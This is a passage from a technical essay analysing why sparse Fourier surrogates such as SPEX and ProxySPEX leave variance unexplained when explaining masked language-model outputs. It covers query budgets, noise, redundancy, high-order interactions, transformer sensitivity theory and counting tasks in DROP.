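The fraction is the sum, over all pairs of units, of the product of the two masks' parity functions. Averaging over many pairs of masks leaves only the squared pair coefficients that the surrogate lacks or has estimated wrongly. Replacing the fraction with n − 2h gives the same total for single units. Kang and colleagues already ran 10,000 random test masks per prompt. For a 300-word review with 24 per cent of the variance unexplained, these masks would give the pair total to within about one percentage point. If pairs accounted for 20 of the 24 points, the gap would be mostly low-order, and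 a better search or a longer list could close it.

### Too few queries

For film reviews, the later SPEX runs that passed an R² of 0.9 are direct evidence that the original search missed terms. Butler and colleagues don't report how many queries those runs took.

The scores at different budgets are harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues repeated their experiments with b = 4, 6 and 8, or 2,688, 10,752 and 43,008 queries for the longest inputs. They state that SPEX often beats additive and second-order models even at the smallest budget, but show these scores only in a chart. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX keeps improving with more queries after the additive model levels off. On HotpotQA, its lead was still growing at the largest budget, so too few queries explain at least part of the unreconstructed output there.

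A useful test would be to keep increasing the number of queries on a few prompts. Raising b from 8 to 10 would quadruple the number of bins and take about 141,000 queries for 300 words, which is feasible for DistilBERT. R² should rise quickly and then level off if a few dozen fairly large terms are missing and they pass the detection limit, but it should rise slowly throughout if thousands of small terms are missing. The SPEX papers report no Llama run that reached a high R² on a long input, so there is no equivalent evidence that a short formula exists for Llama.

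### How missed terms hide others

Every term that SPEX misses remains in the bins as interference. Small, high-order or random components of the output can therefore prevent SPEX from finding large terms that it would otherwise find. This interference enlarges the gap from every other source, but it is not a separate source of variance.

SPEX reads the signs by dividing each shifted value in a bin by the unshifted value. If interference reverses the sign of the unshifted value, it reverses all the check digits at once, and the decoder cannot correct them. SPEX also subtracts each term it accepts from one bin in each of the three sets, so accepting a term that does not exist adds errors to all three.

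An experimenter could estimate how many terms the search misses, without any new queries, by adding known terms to the recorded outputs and running the search again. These could be, for example, twenty parity functions of random pairs that each account for 0.3 per cent of the variance. The fraction recovered would indicate what fraction of real pairs of that size the search is likely to find. Repeating the test with other sizes and orders would replace the rough limits in the table with measured ones.

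### Rounding and numerical noise

Kang and colleagues stored Llama's weights in 8 bits, which rounds them coarsely. This rounding is the same for every mask, so it changes the function under study without making it random. It could add small, irregular jumps to the output as words are hidden, and the Fourier expansion of these jumps would be spread thinly over a huge number of groups. Running the same masked prompt in a different batch can also change the last digits of the result.

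These errors would have to be very large to explain the gap. On the longest DROP passages, 45 per cent of the variance is unexplained. Noise could account for all of it only if the noise had a standard deviation 90 per cent as large as that of the part the surrogate predicts. This is unlikely, though not impossible on a prompt where hiding half the passage barely changes the answer's score. The same 8-bit model also reached an average R² of 0.87 on the shortest HotpotQA inputs, so noise accounted for at most 13 per cent of the variance there. Quantisation is an even less likely cause for film reviews, because Kang and colleagues mention it only for Llama.

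Running a thousand of the masks twice, in different batches, would measure the random part of the noise. Running them again with 16-bit weights would show how much the rounding matters. If the two versions' outputs agreed almost perfectly, numerical error could be ruled out.

### Interactions without nested parts

Unlike SPEX, ProxySPEX has trouble when important groups lack important subsets, because its trees rely on those subsets. Butler and colleagues tested this with two synthetic functions. For the first, they drew ten random groups of five units and gave each group's parity function a random weight between −1 and 1, with no weight on smaller groups. For the second, they drew ten groups the same way but also gave random weights to all their subsets. Boosted trees did well on the second function but badly on the first. The scores appear only in a chart.

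As with the parity of two words, splitting on the units in such a group doesn't improve the prediction until the last split, here the fifth. With 300 units, the chance that four random splits all fall in the same one of the ten groups is about one in seven million. SPEX would probably handle this function easily, since ten terms rarely share a bin and there are no small coefficients to cause sign errors.

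Pure five-way parities are an extreme case, and there is no evidence that they are common in text. In a double negative, each word also has some effect of its own. However, the degree of nesting is unknown for Llama's answers, where ProxySPEX explains the least. To test for non-nested terms, the experimenter could run SPEX and ProxySPEX on the same prompt, add the groups that only SPEX found to the ProxySPEX surrogate, and check whether R² rises on fresh masks. A lack of nesting cannot explain the part of the output that SPEX fails to reconstruct.

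### Redundant evidence

A long text often states the same thing several times. If any one of five sentences is enough for the model to give its answer, the output can be described by a single OR term, but its Fourier expansion needs 31 coefficients of equal size. If this OR term accounts for 5 per cent of the total variance, each coefficient accounts for only 0.16 per cent. That is at or below the SPEX detection limit, so the search could miss most of them. Six such terms would be enough to leave about 30 per cent of the variance unreconstructed.

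With more copies, SPEX's limit on interaction order also matters. If ten sentences repeat the same information, 38 per cent of the OR term's variance comes from interactions among six or more sentences, which SPEX cannot recover. But the term changes only when all ten sentences are masked, which happens in 1 of 1,024 random masks, so it contributes little variance unless its effect is very large. Moderate redundancy, with about four to seven copies, is therefore a more likely cause of the gap than extreme redundancy.

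SPEX does find some redundancy. Kang and colleagues applied it to a model that describes images, blurring parts of a photograph of a dog with a basketball. They found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which they interpreted as redundancy because any one of these parts helps the model recognize the dog. We don't yet know how much redundancy contributes to the missing variance in text.

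An experimenter could add redundancy deliberately. HotpotQA labels the sentences needed for each answer, so one could insert several paraphrases of a labelled sentence and repeat the search with the same number of queries. If redundancy hides terms, R² should fall as the number of paraphrases grows, and adding a single OR term for the sentence and its paraphrases should restore it. If the OR term did restore R², that would also show that the output is still sparse, but in a different basis.

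### Interactions of more than five units

SPEX cannot recover groups of more than five units because of its decoding limit. The best evidence that such groups matter comes from the shortest HotpotQA inputs, where full fits were possible. Orders one to four accounted for 38, 25, 14 and 7 per cent of the variance. If each further order had half the share of the one before, all orders above four would together account for 7 per cent. The fits left 16 per cent unexplained, and ordinary errors in the weights would account for only one or two points of this. The shares of the higher orders may therefore fall by less than half at each step. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures are averages over different questions and a few questions with complicated outputs could produce the same pattern.

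An input of fifteen sentences has 32,768 possible masks, fewer than the number of queries Kang and colleagues used for their longest reviews. Running the model on every mask would give the exact share of each interaction order for these inputs, without search or sampling error.

For long prompts, the experimenter could raise the decoding limit from five to ten. For 300 units, this takes at most 90 shifts (about 70,000 queries) instead of 45. A higher R² alone would not show that higher orders matter, because the search would also recover more pairs, now that it could recover a pair despite eight wrong signs instead of three. The new terms would also have to include groups of six or more units.

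### Why transformers might avoid high orders

Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work as establishing that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, are low-order. One of these works is by Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, who study functions of n bits whose output depends on many of them at once. Their measure of this dependence is *average sensitivity*. It is calculated by flipping each bit in turn, squaring the changes in the output, adding them up and dividing by four, then averaging over all inputs. In the Fourier expansion, this equals the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by its order:

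$$\mathrm{as}_n(f)=\sum_T |T|\,F(T)^2$$

Among functions that output +1 or −1, the parity of all n bits has the highest possible sensitivity, n, because flipping any bit changes the result. A function that returns only the first bit has sensitivity 1. The majority function, which indicates whether most bits are 1, has a sensitivity proportional to √n.

A transformer combines information from different positions by averaging, so changing one of n input bits typically shifts the result by only about 1/n. For the output to depend strongly on every bit, a later step has to magnify these small shifts. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the vectors inside the network to a standard size, can do this if a vector varies very little before rescaling. But a slight change to the network's weights then changes the magnification. Hahn and Rofin prove that if sensitivity grows in proportion to n, even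 tiny random changes to the weights cause substantial errors on sufficiently long inputs. Weights that produce this sensitivity exist, but they are isolated, which would make them hard to find by training.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. For parity, the error caused by disturbing the weights rose steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the mean, the error was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible inputs of random ten-bit functions. On the remaining inputs, the transformers' outputs followed a less sensitive function than the true one. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), later work by Vasudeva and colleagues extends the connection to functions whose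 inputs can take more than two values. For these functions too, lower sensitivity goes with solutions that are less easily disturbed.

This is a good reason to doubt that a language model's output depends on the parity of 300 words, but it is weak evidence against dependence on groups of six or ten. Hahn and Rofin point out that transformers learn the parity of a small, fixed set of bits well. If an output takes only the values +1 and −1 and has an average order of ten on a 300-word text, its sensitivity is a thirtieth of full parity's, and the theorem hardly restricts functions with sensitivity that low.

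The theorem also concerns the absolute size of the changes, whereas R² measures relative size. If masking changes the log-probability of the answer by only 0.01 on some prompt, the sensitivity would be tiny even if those changes came entirely from high-order interactions. A surrogate could then have a low R² without contradicting the theorem.

Low sensitivity also does not imply sparsity. For a majority vote among several hundred words, the best additive model has an R² of about 0.64, close to the additive scores for long reviews. Adding all interactions up to order five raises this only to 0.79, and the coefficients are spread over billions of groups. A sentiment classifier that adds up weak evidence from many words and then saturates could behave partly like this. DistilBERT's output cannot be a pure majority vote, because SPEX would then find almost nothing. But if the output had a component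 of this kind, it would leave a gap that more queries or a higher order limit could not easily close.

Hahn and Rofin also note that their results describe very long inputs, a single output value, and the arrangement of good solutions rather than the training process. The results are for encoders, in which every position can use the whole input. DistilBERT is an encoder, but Llama isn't, because each position in Llama can use only the text before it.

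Average sensitivity is still useful as a measurement. Dividing it by the variance gives the average order of the output's terms, weighted by their variance. To estimate it, the experimenter takes random masks, switches one random unit in each and records the change:

$$\text{average order}=\frac{n}{4\sigma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(S)-f(S\text{ with one unit switched})\big)^2\Big]$$

In the longest reviews, interactions account for 41 per cent of the variance. If they were all pairs, the average order would be 1.41. If the missing 29 per cent consisted entirely of groups of six or more, the average would be at least 2.57. A measured average below 2.57 would therefore rule out such groups as the whole explanation. A higher average would be less conclusive, because a small share of the variance at very high orders can raise it greatly. The average order of a majority vote among 300 words, for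 example, is about 14.

### Counting and arithmetic in DROP

High-order behaviour seems most likely on DROP, because its questions require counting, adding or sorting. The scores partly fit this expectation. In passages of 32 to 63 words, single words explain only 29 per cent of the variance, the lowest additive score of any task, and pairs explain another 24 per cent.

Counting does not necessarily involve high-order interactions, though. Suppose a passage mentions six field goals, the question asks how many there were, and one word is enough to identify each. The score of the original answer, "six", would then be high only if the mask keeps all six words. This is an AND of order six, but 62 of its 63 non-constant Fourier coefficients have order five or less, so the decoding limit would exclude less than 2 per cent of its variance. If the model instead needs four words to recognize each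 event, just three events form an AND of order twelve, which has 61 per cent of its variance above order five. The difficulty would then come from masking words separately, not from counting itself. Masking whole phrases or sentences would reduce the order from twelve to three.

Hahn and Rofin's theorem does not restrict either case, because the answer depends on a few events and not on every word. The scores are not clear evidence that arithmetic causes the unexplained share either. HotpotQA requires no counting, but its longer inputs leave a similar share unexplained. On DROP, the additive score rises from 0.29 to 0.48 as passages get longer, although longer passages should contain more to count. Differences between the questions in each length group could explain this. It is also unclear whether the small Llama model was counting, because Kang and colleagues do not report how often its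 answers were correct.

A more informative test would compare two questions about the same passage, one that requires counting and one that only requires copying a number. The experimenter could use the same masks for both and estimate the share of each order. If counting causes the gap, the gap should be much larger for the counting question.

The prompts also instruct Llama to keep its answers as short as possible. This leaves little room for intermediate steps, which can sharply reduce sensitivity. To find the parity of a long string, for example, a model can write down the parity after each bit, so each step depends only on the previous result and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded, for parity and for any other procedure that tracks a fixed number of states. In their experiment with a transformer trained to write such steps, the solutions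 remained stable even at lengths of around 300.

Each reasoning step is simple, but the final answer may still depend on the whole input. A masking experiment could find low-order or high-order interactions, depending on what it scores. If the experimenter keeps the original reasoning fixed and scores each step separately, each step should involve few units. If the model writes new reasoning for every mask and the experimenter scores only the final answer, errors at different steps combine, and the interactions could again be of high order. Current models often reason at length before answering, so an R² measured on short answers may be too high or too low for them.
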